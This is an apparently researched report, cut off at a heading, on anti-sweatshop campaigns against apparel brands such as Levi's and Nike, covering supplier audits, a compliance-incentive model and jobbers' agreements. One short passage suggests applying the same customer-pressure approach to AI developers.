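# Anti-sweatshop campaigns against apparel and electronics brands, and what they suggest for pressure on AI developers through their customers

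## How brands buy from factories, and why campaigners targeted the brands

The anti-sweatshop movement is a loose set of campaigns by unions, students, churches and labour-rights groups to improve pay and conditions in the factories that make clothes, shoes and electronics. Reformers of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries mostly campaigned against workshops in their own cities, and could press their governments for factory laws. By the 1990s much of the manufacturing had moved to Asia and Latin America, under governments that American and European campaigners could not vote out, so the campaigners targeted the companies whose names were on the labels. The companies responded with written standards and factory inspections, and after 2013 many signed contracts that unions could enforce.

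### Contract manufacturing

Brands such as Nike and H&M design, advertise and sell clothes, but another company usually sews them. The supplier is the factory or the manufacturing company that owns it. The brand usually owns no part of the factory and employs nobody in it. It buys from the supplier through a purchase order, which specifies the design, quantity, price and delivery date.

Levi Strauss & Co., the jeans company, adopted this arrangement late. It was almost the only major American clothing firm still producing in its own factories, but by 1991 it also had nearly 700 outside contractors, according to *Levi Strauss & Co. Global Sourcing Guidelines*, a Stanford teaching case (Baron and Adams, 1994).

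Buyers tend to open negotiations over a basic garment by naming a price. *Squeezed Dry* (Hachfeld and Eckerlein, 2026), a study for the Swiss campaign group Public Eye, drew on interviews with nine merchandisers, buying-house specialists and factory managers in Bangladesh. Many of them described buyers who arrive with a fixed target price, compare it with the cheapest offer in any country, and sometimes try to renegotiate after production has begun. Many buyers pay about $2 to $3 for a plain cotton T-shirt, and some pay less than $1. Factories often take orders at or below cost in slack months, because idle sewing lines cost money too. European importers paid roughly a quarter more for cotton T-shirts in 2025 than in 2001, which is 30% less after adjusting for European inflation. Public Eye campaigns for higher prices, and nine interviews is a small sample. Some of the large buyers objected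 that average prices ignore product mix and efficiency gains, though none of them supplied other figures.

Anner (2019), in *Squeezing workers' rights in global supply chains*, found the same pattern in a larger sample, surveying owners and managers of 223 Bangladeshi garment factories in 2016 and 2017. Between 2011 and 2016, the average price per piece, before international shipping, fell from $5.03 to $4.64. The time that buyers allowed for making and shipping an order fell from 93 days to 86, and the wait for payment after shipment grew by about a fifth. In December 2013 the Bangladeshi government raised the minimum wage by 77%, to $68 a month, and 87% of the suppliers said that their buyers did not pay higher prices afterwards. Factory owners have an incentive to portray their buyers as stingy, but trade records, which do not depend on their word, also show that the price of Bangladeshi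 cotton trousers fell by 10% between 2015 and 2017 while the price of cotton rose by 22%.

It is harder to establish how common selling at a loss is. In 2016 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour, surveyed suppliers in many industries. According to the Ethical Trading Initiative, an alliance of companies, unions and charities that took part in the work, 39% of respondents were accepting orders below the cost of production. But only 1,454 (3.5%) of the 41,387 suppliers the ILO contacted replied, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to reply.

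Brands can set such terms because a few large buyers choose among many factories. Anner traces the imbalance to growing concentration among retailers, the end of textile quotas, and the entry of China and then Vietnam into the World Trade Organization, which gave buyers alternative suppliers. Other scholars have argued that power shifted towards the factories as they took on more of the work, such as sourcing fabric. Falling prices are evidence against that view, at least in Bangladesh. A very large supplier such as Foxconn, which assembles Apple's phones, has more bargaining power than a T-shirt factory.

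Anner also describes how the pressure reaches workers. An owner who can't cut wages below the legal minimum can raise the hourly target instead, say from 80 sewing operations to 90. When orders swing from month to month, the owner hires for the slow months and covers the peaks with overtime, or passes work to a smaller workshop that the brand has never approved. Rent does not fall in a slow month, so owners are drawn to cheap buildings, which have bad wiring and crowded exits.

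A government could stop much of this by enforcing its own labour law. Bangladesh has about 436 inspectors for more than 83,000 factories and other establishments, or roughly 190 each. An adviser to the prime minister gave those figures in an April 2026 speech, reported by the state news agency, BSS, in *Nazrul for institutional strengthening to enforce labour laws*. Ahmed's *Enabling sustained labour rights in Bangladesh*, an article from a Dhaka think tank, mentions complaints of "insufficient intent" at the inspectorate as well as its limited capacity. Anner suggests that officials may enforce the law weakly because they fear strict enforcement would drive investors to another country. Garments made up about three quarters of Bangladesh's exports in 2015.

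### The terms

The word sweatshop comes from subcontracting. In the New York clothing trade of the 1880s, a middleman took a contract at one price, paid his workers less, and kept the difference, which people said he had "sweated" out of them. Working days of 15 or 16 hours were common. GAO's *“Sweatshops” in the U.S.* (1988), a study by the auditing office of the US Congress, opens with this history. Its staff found no definition of a sweatshop in federal law, so they defined it as a business that regularly breaks both wage or child-labour laws and safety or health laws.

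Most people now use "sweatshop" more loosely, for a workplace with very low pay, long hours or unsafe conditions, often in breach of local law. A garment shop that pays less than the legal minimum and blocks its fire exit with stock is a sweatshop in either sense. Some of the American officials GAO surveyed blamed sweatshops on too few inspectors and weak penalties, so poor enforcement isn't limited to poor countries.

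A code of conduct is a brand's written list of labour and safety standards that its suppliers must meet. Levi Strauss & Co. has one of the oldest, and its manual for the code, the *2025 Supplier Code of Conduct Implementation Guidebook* (2025), runs to about 300 pages and covers subjects ranging from child labour to laser engraving. The code requires workers to be at least 15, or older where local law sets a higher minimum age or requires children to stay in school longer. It also covers freedom of association, meaning workers' right to form and join unions and to bargain together.

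Levi's requires suppliers to remove 14-year-olds from their factories even in countries where the legal working age is 14. This is an example of private regulation, in which a company or non-governmental body, rather than the state, sets and enforces the standard.

Human Rights Watch (2020), the campaigning organisation, describes social audits as periodic workplace inspections. They check a factory against a code, and are usually done by the brand's own staff or a hired firm. An auditor might read a factory's time records, interview its workers, and find 16-year-olds working overtime that is illegal at their age. More thorough audits cost more money. In Human Rights Watch's *Obsessed with Audit Tools, Missing the Goal* (2022), one person with experience of the work said that a serious inquiry would also mean visiting workers at home and protecting them from retaliation, and added, "time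 is not part of this whole game."

Remediation means fixing a fault that an inspection found. For example, a factory with no minimum-age policy might write one and train its hiring staff to apply it. Levi's gives each fault one of four ratings, each with its own deadline.

| Rating | Examples | Time allowed for repair |
|---|---|---|
| Zero tolerance | Underage workers, forced labour, falsified records, infringement of freedom of association | None: repair must be immediate |
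| Immediate action plus | Unpaid overtime premiums, too few emergency exits, verbal abuse | Up to one month |
| Immediate action | Guards who intimidate workers, no confidential way to complain | Up to two months |
| Continuous improvement | Incomplete company policies, permits still pending | Four to six months |

A supplier that misses a deadline in either of the middle ratings moves up to the next one. At the top rating, the penalty is the loss of orders. A factory that hopes to become a supplier gets no orders while it has a zero-tolerance fault, but an existing supplier with the same fault generally keeps its orders unless it is unwilling or unable to fix the fault. There is a case for that patience, since workers lose their jobs when a brand leaves, but it also weakens the threat to existing suppliers.

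The measures described so far depend on the brand, which writes the code, pays for or accepts the audit, and decides what to do about the result. A binding agreement, by contrast, is a contract that another party, such as a union, can enforce through arbitration or in court. The best-known example is the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, which brands and unions signed after the Rana Plaza factory building collapsed there in 2013.

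### Why the brand and not the factory

The abuses happened in the factories, but a campaigner in New York had no leverage over a factory owner in Honduras. Few Americans could have named the factory, none bought from it directly, and its owner had no American reputation to protect.

Campaigners targeted brands partly because bad publicity could hurt them. In 1996 the labour campaigner Charles Kernaghan showed that workers in Honduras, including a girl who had started at 13, were sewing a clothing line named after the television host Kathie Lee Gifford. The line was sold at Walmart, with labels promising a share of the profits to children's causes. Gifford first denied the charge, then promised to clean up the line. Campaigners could also reach a brand's customers by handing out leaflets in shops, and students could lobby universities that licensed their names to Nike. Brands, unlike campaigners,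 could also put pressure on a factory by threatening to withhold its next order.

Baron and Adams recount that some Levi's executives feared for the company's image once it depended on contractors. Levi Strauss & Co. states that it wrote its code "on its own initiative" in 1991. Other accounts date the code to 1992 and tie it to a US Labor Department investigation of supplier factories on Saipan, an American island territory in the Pacific. Three of the code's four ratings still count damage to Levi's corporate reputation, alongside harm to people, as grounds for treating a fault as serious.

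To see which companies campaigners targeted, the sociologists Tim Bartley and Curtis Child searched trade journals for protests against 151 large American clothing, textile and footwear companies between 1993 and 2000, according to Ohio State University's *Study Finds Why Some Firms are “Named and Shamed” by Activists* (2014). Large companies, companies with prominent brands and companies with good reputations drew more protest, and a company with all three traits was almost certain to be a target. Heavy reliance on foreign factories made no clear difference. Trade journals may well give more space to protests against famous firms, which would exaggerate the pattern somewhat, but the pattern fits what campaigners said they were doing.

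The famous companies may have deserved some of the criticism they drew. Bartley told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that he suspected companies built on marketing were harder on their suppliers than the rest of the industry. Whether or not he was right, a company that sold unbranded socks could buy from the same kind of factory without being criticized for it.

### Timeline, 1991 to 2026

- 1991: Levi Strauss & Co., by its own dating, wrote its code for suppliers.
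- 1996: Kernaghan exposed the Kathie Lee Gifford clothing line.
- 1998: American students founded United Students Against Sweatshops.
- 2000: Students and universities set up the Worker Rights Consortium to investigate factories that make college clothing.
- 2005: Nike published a list of its supplier factories.
- 2010: A series of suicides at Foxconn's plants in China brought protests against Apple.
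- April 2013: Rana Plaza collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people.
- May 2013: Brands and unions signed the Bangladesh Accord.
- 2021: Brands and unions signed a successor, the International Accord.
- 2022: The United States began to bar goods from Xinjiang, in western China, unless importers could show that no forced labour had gone into them.
- 2024: The European Union adopted a directive that obliges large companies to look for abuses in their supply chains and act on them.
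- 2026: Hachfeld and Eckerlein published the prices that individual brands pay for T-shirts from Bangladesh.

### Two questions

A campaign of this kind succeeds only if it changes what the brand demands of its suppliers and those demands change what the factory does.

A brand can change its policies without improving conditions for factory workers. *Field opacity and practice-outcome decoupling* (Kuruvilla, Liu and colleagues, 2020) starts from this puzzle: more and more companies have adopted private regulation, while a growing body of research finds no lasting improvement for workers. A new code is good evidence that the brand has changed, but almost no evidence that conditions have improved. Showing that requires pay records, fire-door inspections, accident counts and union membership figures. Audit reports are harder to classify because they describe the factory but come from the brand's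 own system.

A brand demands several things of its suppliers at once. Levi's tells its suppliers that its code of conduct matters as much as quality and delivery times. Yet the Ethical Trading Initiative reports that in the ILO's survey, 60% of suppliers said buyers expected them to carry the full cost of social compliance. A brand that adds a clause to its code without changing the price it pays may not put any more pressure on the factory owner to comply.

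The same two steps appear in a newer proposal about artificial intelligence. An AI developer is a company that trains advanced AI models and sells access to them, and an AI customer is a company, public body or person that pays for or uses those models. The AI customer takes the place of the brand, and the AI developer takes the place of the factory. Campaigners would press a customer such as a bank or ministry, which would then make safety a condition of its contract with the developer. The test would be whether the pressure changed what the customer demanded, and whether the developer trained, tested or released its models differently as a result. The comparison is inexact in places, most obviously because AI developers, unlike garment factories, are themselves household names.

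## Theory: when a supplier gains by complying and when by cheating

When a factory's main customer adds a code of conduct to its contracts, the factory owner can raise pay and clear the fire exits, or change nothing and hope that nobody notices. Because bad publicity influences the brand but not the owner, *Outsourcing Corporate Accountability* (2022), a law article, concludes that governments and others must find incentives that suit the suppliers' own business. Economists have a standard way to model such incentives, which they developed for minimum-wage laws.

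### The compliance inequality

In 1979 the economists Orley Ashenfelter and Robert Smith modelled a firm deciding whether to pay the legal minimum wage. Harrison and Scorse (2004), in *Moving Up or Moving Out?*, applied the model to Indonesian factories, which faced both a rising minimum wage and anti-sweatshop campaigns. It needs four quantities:

- π(w) is the firm's profit if it violates the law and pays w, the wage it would choose for itself.
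- π(M) is its profit if it complies and pays M, the legal minimum.
- μ is the probability that someone catches the violation.
- F is the penalty.

A firm that violates the law earns π(w) if nobody catches it. If somebody does, it has to pay the legal wage after all and the penalty on top, which leaves π(M) − F. Its expected profit is therefore (1 − μ)π(w) + μπ(M) − μF. Complying would earn π(M) for certain, so the firm gains by violating if

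(1 − μ)[π(w) − π(M)] − μF > 0

Suppose complying with a brand's code would cost a factory $100,000 a year, and a violation has a 10% chance of being detected. An owner who violates the code saves the $100,000 if undetected, but loses the savings and pays a penalty F if caught. The expected savings are $90,000 and the expected penalty is a tenth of F, so F must exceed $900,000 to deter the violation. If the chance of detection is 50%, the expected savings fall to $50,000 and F need only exceed $100,000.

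Chang and Ehrlich (1985), in *On the Economics of Compliance with the Minimum Wage Law*, put the same condition more simply. The total a firm loses when inspectors catch it, including any money it must repay, has to exceed its saving divided by the probability of detection. At 10% detection that is ten times the saving, or $1 million in the example. Back pay alone therefore cannot deter, because an owner who is caught and repays the $100,000 is no worse off than one who complied, and an owner who escapes detection is $100,000 ahead. Chang and Ehrlich also corrected a mistake in the 1979 paper about the effect of labour demand, but the correction does not change this example.

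In Indonesia in the mid-1990s, the fine for paying less than the minimum wage was about $50. With $100,000 at stake, a $50 fine deters only an owner who is more than 99.9% sure of being caught. Around half of Indonesian firms paid less than the minimum. Harrison and Scorse expected exporters and foreign-owned firms to comply more, because campaigners watched them more closely and a bad reputation would hurt them more.

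Penalties in rich countries are often too small as well. *Incentives to Comply with the Minimum Wage in the US and UK* (Stansbury, 2024) found that investigators imposed a civil fine in only 6.5% of about 161,000 federal investigations since 2005 in which American firms owed wages. A typical American firm would have to expect a 47% to 83% chance of being caught before compliance became more profitable than cheating, and for many firms the real chance is much lower. *The Expected Penalty for Committing a Crime* (Lott and Roberts, 1995) had concluded the opposite, that the expected costs of cheating were high enough to make compliance rational. Stansbury's data cover every federal investigation concluded in the period, but they leave out damage to reputation, which matters a great deal to a famous brand and very little to most of its suppliers.

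The model assumes that owners calculate whether to underpay, but some do so by mistake. Still, Stansbury cites research on American states showing that higher penalties reduced violations, so at least some owners seem to take penalties into account.

### When the brand will not cancel the order

A brand can punish a factory by no longer buying from it, though it cannot impose fines as a government can. In this case, F is the profit the owner expected to make on the brand's future orders, multiplied by the chance that the brand cancels them.

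Say those orders are worth $1 million in future profit. If the chance of detection is 10%, certain cancellation is just enough to deter cheating. If the owner thinks the brand would cancel only one time in five, the expected loss from being caught falls to $200,000, and the chance of detection would have to exceed one in three to deter cheating.

The one-in-five figure may be too high. Anner, Bair and Blasi (2012) report in *Buyer Power, Pricing Practices, and Labor Outcomes in Global Supply Chains* that a supplier with competitive prices rarely loses a client over violations, unless they are persistent or as bad as child labour. One Central American contractor with a good record told them that no customer had ever paid extra for it, and that customers cared about the seven cents they could save by having the same product made in Vietnam. "They say they care," the contractor said, "but the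 incentive system is set up to care more about price."

Cancelling also hurts the brand, which has to find another factory, risk late deliveries and perhaps pay more, since the violations may have helped keep the first factory's prices low. *Social Responsibility Auditing in Supply Chain Networks* models how a buyer with many suppliers weighs these drawbacks. The buyer profits most by first auditing and dropping some suppliers, starting with the least valuable in the simplest version of the model. The buyer then either pays to fix the violations at all the remaining suppliers or stops auditing and tolerates them. If brands behave this way, the factories they depend on most are the least likely to lose their contracts.

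Most factories also sell to several brands. Suppose the $1 million of future profit comes in equal parts from ten of them. Any one brand can take away only $100,000 by leaving, far below the $900,000 loss needed to deter cheating when the chance of detection is 10%. All ten leaving together would be enough. But auditing costs money and finding a new factory takes effort, so each brand would rather free-ride, letting the other nine audit the factory and threaten to leave while still benefiting from the safer factory.

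*Improving Supplier Compliance Through Joint and Shared Audits with Collective Penalty* (Caro, Chintapalli and colleagues, 2018) models two brands that buy from one supplier. Each brand chooses how thoroughly to audit, the supplier chooses how far to comply, and a brand that finds a violation rejects the goods. When the brands pay for one audit together and both punish a failure, the supplier complies more and earns less, while the brands earn more. If a scandal would cost the brands more than compliance costs the supplier, they can compensate the supplier and still gain. Sharing the results of separate audits also helps if both brands act on them, but under narrower conditions. The model assumes that brands carry out the punishment, so joint auditing increases the penalty but doesn't make the threat more credible.

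*Supplier Centrality and Auditing Priority in Socially-Responsible Supply Chains* models two competing brands that share one supplier and each have another of their own. Competition leads both to avoid auditing the shared supplier, since a brand that pays to clean up that factory also helps its rival. Auditing it would nevertheless raise their combined profit.

Brands often told Anner and colleagues that they bought too little of a factory's output to do anything about a violation. Richard Locke, who studied Nike's suppliers, and his co-authors largely accept that explanation. Anner and colleagues reply that brands choose to spread their orders across more factories than they need, and could buy more from fewer. Both have a point on the arithmetic above, since a brand that buys a tenth of a factory's output has little leverage there but could have had more by buying a larger share.

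### What the auditor reports and what the factory hides

Detection depends on what the auditor reports as well as what the auditor sees. A factory that pays for its own social audit wants a clean report and, if it can choose the auditor, may hire a more lenient one next year. A brand that pays may also prefer a clean report, because a finding of locked exits forces it to act or leaves proof that it knew. If an auditor sees a violation every year but reports it only one year in ten, the owner faces a 10% chance of detection each year, even though the brand can truthfully say that it audits all its factories annually.

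Auditors and brands also face pressure to find problems. An auditing firm may lose clients if it passes a building shortly before it collapses, and a brand that fears a scandal has good reason to want bad news early and in private. We can't tell from the theory alone which pressure is stronger.

The owner can also lower the chance of detection. Suppose that chance is 50% and the penalty is $200,000, twice what is needed to deter cheating. For $10,000, the owner can keep a second set of time records that cuts the chance of detection to 10%. Cheating then costs an average of $40,000, which is the $10,000 plus a tenth of $300,000 (the penalty and the lost saving). Complying costs $100,000. Even if the brand doubled the penalty, cheating would cost an average of only $60,000.

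An owner can often cheat without forging records. A factory can adopt an overtime policy, pin it to the wall and train a manager to explain it, while supervisors keep the sewing lines running until ten at night. An auditor who mainly reads documents will find the policy in order. This works better when violations leave no trace, such as a supervisor's warning to a union organiser, than when anyone walking past can see them, such as a blocked exit.

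### Shared liability and the jobbers' agreements

The examples so far treat the price of the order as fixed. Anner and colleagues argue that the low prices brands pay are the root of the problem, and that audits miss it because they look only at the factory. In the inequality, a lower price also shrinks the penalty F, which is the profit the supplier would lose. A factory might make $60,000 a year on a brand's orders while violating the code. If complying cost $100,000, that profit would become a $40,000 loss. The owner would be better off losing the orders than complying, so threatening to cancel them would not work.

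Their evidence is two trends between 1989 and 2010. The inflation-adjusted price that American importers paid per square metre of clothing fell by 48%, and the average workers' rights score of the 20 largest exporting countries to the United States fell from 1.33 to 0.33, on a scale from 0 to 2. But the scores cover whole countries rather than garment factories, and much else changed in those two decades, including the end of textile quotas. The correlation is therefore a weaker argument than the arithmetic of the squeezed factory.

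Anner and colleagues argue that if a brand's price causes a violation, the brand should share legal responsibility for it, and they point out that American garment workers once won such an arrangement. From the 1920s, the International Ladies Garment Workers' Union signed contracts with jobbers as well as with the contractors who employed its members. Jobbers designed and sold clothes but had contractors sew them, much as Nike does today. The early contracts were hard to enforce because jobbers moved their orders to non-union shops in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. The system took hold in the 1930s, when new laws had strengthened the unions and the jobbers had formed associations that could bargain for a whole segment of the trade.

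A jobbers' agreement bound the jobber in several ways:

- The jobber had to pay the contractor enough to cover union wages, plus a reasonable amount for overhead and profit. An independent arbitrator settled disputes.
- It could use only unionized contractors, had to register them for the life of the agreement (typically three years), and could drop one only for poor quality or late delivery.
- It paid for pensions, health insurance and holidays directly into funds that the union ran, so workers kept those benefits if the contractor went bankrupt. It was usually also liable for up to two weeks of unpaid wages.

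Contractors could no longer win orders by underpaying workers, since every jobber in the association had to cover the same wages. The union enforced its agreements with the jobbers itself and could call a strike against one who cheated. In a 1959 Senate debate over whether to exempt these agreements from a new labour law, Barry Goldwater, a conservative who had worked in clothing retail, said "I have seen sweatshops disappear." Congress granted the exemption. A federal minimum wage was also introduced in the 1930s, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the agreements.

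They declined because production moved out of the union's reach, first to the American South and then to Mexico and the Caribbean. *Lead Firms, Joint Liability and the Regulation of Work* (2014), a conference paper on the same history, describes how the model has inspired new efforts to negotiate "buyer agreements".

Statutes can also make a brand liable without its consent. *Production Liability* (2019) argues for this because the law has regulated working conditions through employers, and the employers of most clothing workers are almost beyond its reach. Other firms in the supply chain are within its reach and better placed to improve conditions. California holds clothing brands liable for wages that their contractors in the state fail to pay, even if the brands didn't know. New York does so only if the brands knew or should have known. Anner and colleagues cite a study that found California's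 law helped workers recover wages, though weak enforcement by the state limited the effect.

The federal government can also embargo goods made in breach of wage law. Stansbury found that it used this power in 43% of the garment and textile cases it detected, compared with 0.15% in other industries. An embargo harms the brand as well as the contractor, which gives the brand a reason to monitor the contractor. But random inspections cited by Stansbury still found violations in 85% of American garment workplaces, so even a penalty on the brand's own goods does not guarantee compliance.

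### The argument that standards cost jobs

Everything above assumes that compliance is good for workers, but Brown, Deardorff and Stern (2004), in *The Effects of Multinational Production on Wages and Working Conditions*, doubt that it is when the standard is expensive. They argue that multinationals and their subcontractors already pay more on average than the local alternatives. Clothing and shoe production is also "footloose", because a sewing line is easy to set up elsewhere. As wages rose in Japan, and then in South Korea and Taiwan, the work moved to China and Southeast Asia. A brand that has to pay more in one country may also move its production, and the workers it leaves behind may end up in worse jobs or none.

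Campaigners answer that wages are a tiny part of the price. Nike reported a labour cost of $2.43 on a pair of shoes that sold for $65, so doubling it would add less than 4% to the retail price. Brown and colleagues object that the comparison ignores transport, advertising and distribution, and that a company that can afford higher wages can still move. They also argue that a living wage in every country would not solve the problem, since employers would then favour the countries where workers were productive enough to justify the wage.

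In September 2000 a group of trade specialists that included Deardorff and Stern wrote to about 600 American university presidents, warning that the codes their institutions were adopting might be ill-informed. The letter had 352 signatories, most of them economists. A year later 434 scholars, nearly three quarters of them economists, signed a reply. They agreed that caution was necessary but saw no reason to assume that reasonable standards would necessarily eliminate jobs.

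Whether a standard drives a brand to another country depends largely on what it costs to meet. Tripling wages might, but unlocking a fire exit costs almost nothing and will not. Anner and colleagues' history also supports the economists on one point, since the jobbers did move production away. In their data, the Dominican Republic's score for workers' rights rose between 2000 and 2010 while its share of American clothing imports fell from 5.2% to under 1%. But relocation isn't inevitable. Harrison and Scorse (2010), in *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism*, found large wage gains in Indonesia and more closures of small plants, but no significant effect on employment.

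### Predictions that data can test

| If this is true | Then the data should show |
|---|---|
| Owners weigh detection against penalties | More compliance on standards that are easy to check, and in factories that sell mostly to one demanding brand |
| Brands rarely carry out the threat | Factories that fail audits keep their orders about as often as factories that pass |
| Brands free-ride on one another | More compliance where brands audit and punish together |
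| Auditors favour whoever pays them | Cleaner reports when the factory pays, even if conditions are the same |
| Suppliers comply on paper | Better policies and records, with little change in hours, pay or union membership |
| Low prices cause violations | More violations after a brand cuts its prices, with auditing unchanged |
| Costly standards drive work away | Closures and job losses in the factories that campaigners target |

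Locke and his co-authors argue that factories improve more when a brand's staff teach managers how to comply than when the brand threatens them. This is consistent with the inequality, because training can make compliance cheaper. If it cuts the cost of compliance from $100,000 to $40,000, the penalty needed at a 10% chance of detection falls from $900,000 to $360,000. Re:Structure Lab's *Cooperation and Punishment in Private Regulation of Labor Standards* describes a direct test, which compares how suppliers responded to a failed audit when the brand offered only collaboration and when it also threatened penalties.

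The number of violations found in inspections is, on its own, a poor test of any of these predictions. A brand that sends better auditors will record more violations in the first year even if every factory has improved, and auditors will find fewer violations at a factory that learns to keep a second set of books.

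## Nike and the universities that license clothing

Between 1992 and 2005, Nike went from treating its suppliers' workers as somebody else's employees to publishing the address of every factory that made Nike-brand goods. It made five concessions in those years, all under criticism, and each left out something campaigners wanted.

### Ballinger's surveys and Nike's denials

Jeff Ballinger, an American lawyer and former textile-union organizer, spent nearly four years in Indonesia checking whether export factories paid the legal minimum wage. The US government's aid agency funded the work, giving $40,000 in 1989 and later $600,000 for a survey covering 165,000 workers. *Strategic Public Relations, Sweatshops, and the Making of a Global Movement* (Bullert 2000) reports that 56% of the companies in the first survey paid less than the minimum, and that factories making Nike shoes were among the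 worst. Some kept workers on a lower training wage for months or years.

In August 1992, Harper's Magazine printed the wage slip of a worker named Sadisah, with notes by Ballinger. In *The new free-trade heel*, Ballinger (1992) calculated that Sadisah earned just under 14 cents an hour and that the labour in an $80 pair of Nikes cost about 12 cents.

The 12 cents figure was probably too low by a factor of ten. *Nike in Indonesia*, a 1995 letter to the Los Angeles Times from Gibbs, Nike's communications director, made that complaint. A fired worker who toured the United States a year later gave her audiences a figure of $1.33. The mistake did the campaign little harm, since $1.33 is still a very small part of $80. Gibbs also wrote that new workers earned 1.5 times the minimum wage, which may have been true by 1995 without contradicting what Ballinger had found several years earlier.

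According to a course text from MIT OpenCourseWare, Nike first responded that the workers were employed by its contractors and were not its problem. Strikes in Indonesia rose from 60 in 1990 to 190 in 1992. Nike adopted a code of conduct in 1992, the year of the Harper's article, and from 1994 it paid the accounting firm Ernst & Young to audit factories against the code. The code did not provide for inspections by anyone Nike was not paying. *The Nike Controversy*, by Wilsey and Lichtig, reprints at length a speech in which Phil Knight, Nike's founder and chief executive, responded to this objection. He found it "pretty funny" because, he said, independence is the reason accounting firms exist.

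Little of this reached American shoppers. Bullert counted 21 US press articles from 1989 to 1995 that linked Nike to strikes in Indonesia. According to a 1999 article in The American Prospect, a liberal magazine, the early campaigns against Nike and Gap "largely fizzled".

### Publicity, and Knight's pledges of 1998

In 1996 Life magazine published a photograph of a 12-year-old boy in Pakistan sewing a Nike football, and the Kathie Lee Gifford scandal broke the same year. That summer Global Exchange, a San Francisco human-rights group with its own publicist, brought a fired Indonesian worker named Cicih Sukaesih to five American cities. Universities paid fees for her talks, so the group had to spend only about $1,500, on air fares. A New York Times columnist wrote about her just before she arrived, and reporters accompanied her to Nike's shops. By Bullert's count, major newspapers' coverage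 of the campaign nearly tripled that year. Ballinger credited Global Exchange with turning his small, struggling campaign into a much larger one.

Sukaesih and 23 others had lost their jobs after 600 workers walked out to demand the legal minimum wage. According to Press for Change, Ballinger's newsletter, the factory corrected most of the violations after the strike but dismissed the organizers, and Indonesia's highest labour court then ordered it to rehire them. The workers' strike therefore had an effect at that factory before the American publicity began.

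In September 1996 Nike's shareholders voted down a church pension fund's proposal for an independent review of the factories. Knight still promised a review with published findings, according to Baum's Associated Press report, *Nike Says Group Will Have Chance To Review Asian Factories* (1996). Nike chose the reviewer itself, hiring Andrew Young, a former civil-rights leader and mayor of Atlanta. Young concluded in 1997 that the company was "doing a good job", and Nike publicized his verdict in full-page newspaper advertisements.

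Within months somebody leaked one of Ernst & Young's confidential audits, of a shoe factory near Ho Chi Minh City. In *Nike's Initiative to Improve Factory Conditions*, the journalist Danielle Knight (1998) reports that the audit found carcinogens at 177 times the local legal limit in parts of the plant and employees working 65 hours a week for $10. In April 1998 a lawsuit in California accused Nike of misleading the public about its factories.

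On 12 May 1998 Phil Knight told the National Press Club in Washington that Nike's products had become "synonymous with slave wages, forced overtime and arbitrary abuse". He promised to:

- raise the minimum age for new workers to 18 in shoe factories and 16 elsewhere
- meet American standards for indoor air in shoe factories
- include non-governmental groups in factory monitoring
- offer after-hours schooling in shoe factories
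- lend money to families who wanted to start small businesses
- pay for university research and public forums on responsible business.

Knight made no promise about wages or the length of the working day. Campaigners wanted average pay to rise from about $1.60 a day to $3.

Nike's share price had also fallen by almost half in a year, which Danielle Knight attributes to an oversupply of shoes and the Asian financial crisis, so it is hard to say how much the campaign alone contributed to the speech. The pledges do address the campaigners' complaints about factory air, workers' ages and outside monitoring, but not the complaints that would have cost the most to settle.

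In 2001 Global Exchange checked each of the pledges, and Green Left's *Still waiting for Nike to do it* (2001) summarizes the results. Nike had arranged one audit of one factory by a non-profit group. Fewer than 2% of workers had taken the courses, mainly because they could not afford to give up overtime. Factory owners knew when air tests were coming and could change their chemicals for the day. Nike was also paying for a worker survey through the Global Alliance for Workers and Communities, which it had co-founded. Hinman's *Nike forced into self-criticism* (2001) dismisses the alliance as a front, though the alliance's interviews with about 4,000 Indonesian workers found sexual harassment and unpaid overtime.

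A year earlier, Global Exchange's own Medea Benjamin had praised Nike for removing toxic glues from its Vietnamese factories and for getting its Indonesian contractors to pay the minimum wage, and other activists attacked her for it. The evidence on glue is fairly good. By Nike's figures, solvent use fell from 340 grams per pair of shoes in 1995 to 16 grams about nine years later. Nike's own researchers had developed a water-based glue, so the company could reduce solvent use by changing the shoe's specification, whereas improvements in overtime and union rights depended on each factory manager behaving differently.

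### How students used the licences

An American university owns its name and logo, and lets clothing companies print them on sweatshirts in return for a royalty. The Chronicle of Higher Education (1998) put this trade at $2.5 billion a year, within a sports-licensing market of perhaps $15 billion. A licence is a contract, so a university can add labour terms to it and end it if the company breaks them. Students who wanted such terms had to persuade one university president rather than millions of shoppers, and they could put pressure on the president by occupying the president's office.

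A university that licenses clothing is a seller, so it gives up royalties if it refuses a licence, whereas a customer who refuses to buy keeps the money.

Duke University students began campaigning in 1997, and in March 1998 Duke adopted a code that banned child labour, recognized the right to form unions and required licensees to name their factories. Campus groups formed United Students Against Sweatshops (USAS) that summer. In 1999 students occupied buildings at Duke, Georgetown, Wisconsin, Michigan and Arizona, where the sit-in lasted more than 200 hours. The American Prospect reported that all five universities agreed to demand factory addresses, and that others, including Brown and Princeton, did so without a sit-in. Outsiders needed the addresses to find and inspect the factories.

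Nike at first offered to disclose its factory locations only if universities demanded the same of its competitors. "We don't have leverage on other companies," its director of labour practices said in the Arizona Daily Wildcat's *Nike stands by its conditional promise*. "Universities do have some leverage." In October 1999 Nike named 42 factories to students' groups at five universities. *Nike Releases Locations, Names of 42 College Apparel Factories* (Ginsberg, 1999) quotes a Harvard student's complaint that none of them was in Indonesia and many were in the United States. Two months later seven universities told all their licensees to disclose their manufacturing sites by 1 January 2000 (Seguine, 1999, *Apparel licensees formally notified to disclose manufacturing sites by Jan. 1*). By March, 93% of Duke's 409 licensees had complied (Duke Today, 2000).

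Nike put its list of university suppliers online in 2000, and in April 2005 it published the names and locations of all 700 or so factories making Nike-brand goods. Nike (2005) described this as voluntary and said it would help companies monitor the factories they shared. The company had stopped issuing responsibility reports in 2002 because of the California lawsuit over its public statements, so the suit reduced Nike's disclosure for almost three years.

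The Maquila Solidarity Network's *Nike Corporate Responsibility Report 2005* (2005), an assessment by a Canadian labour-rights group, called Nike's factory list a major breakthrough, because other brands had insisted that factory addresses were trade secrets. It also noted that the list left out factories making goods for Converse and other brands that Nike owned, and that Nike published its audit findings by region rather than by factory, so nobody could match a bad result to an address. According to the assessment, Nike also did not commit to a living wage or to keep buying from factories where workers formed unions.

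Of Nike's concessions, factory disclosure has the strongest evidence of campaign influence. When Nike named factories in 1999, it named only those that made university clothing, and it gave the names to the universities whose students had asked for them. Falling sales or a general change in management's views would not explain that pattern.

### Two monitoring bodies

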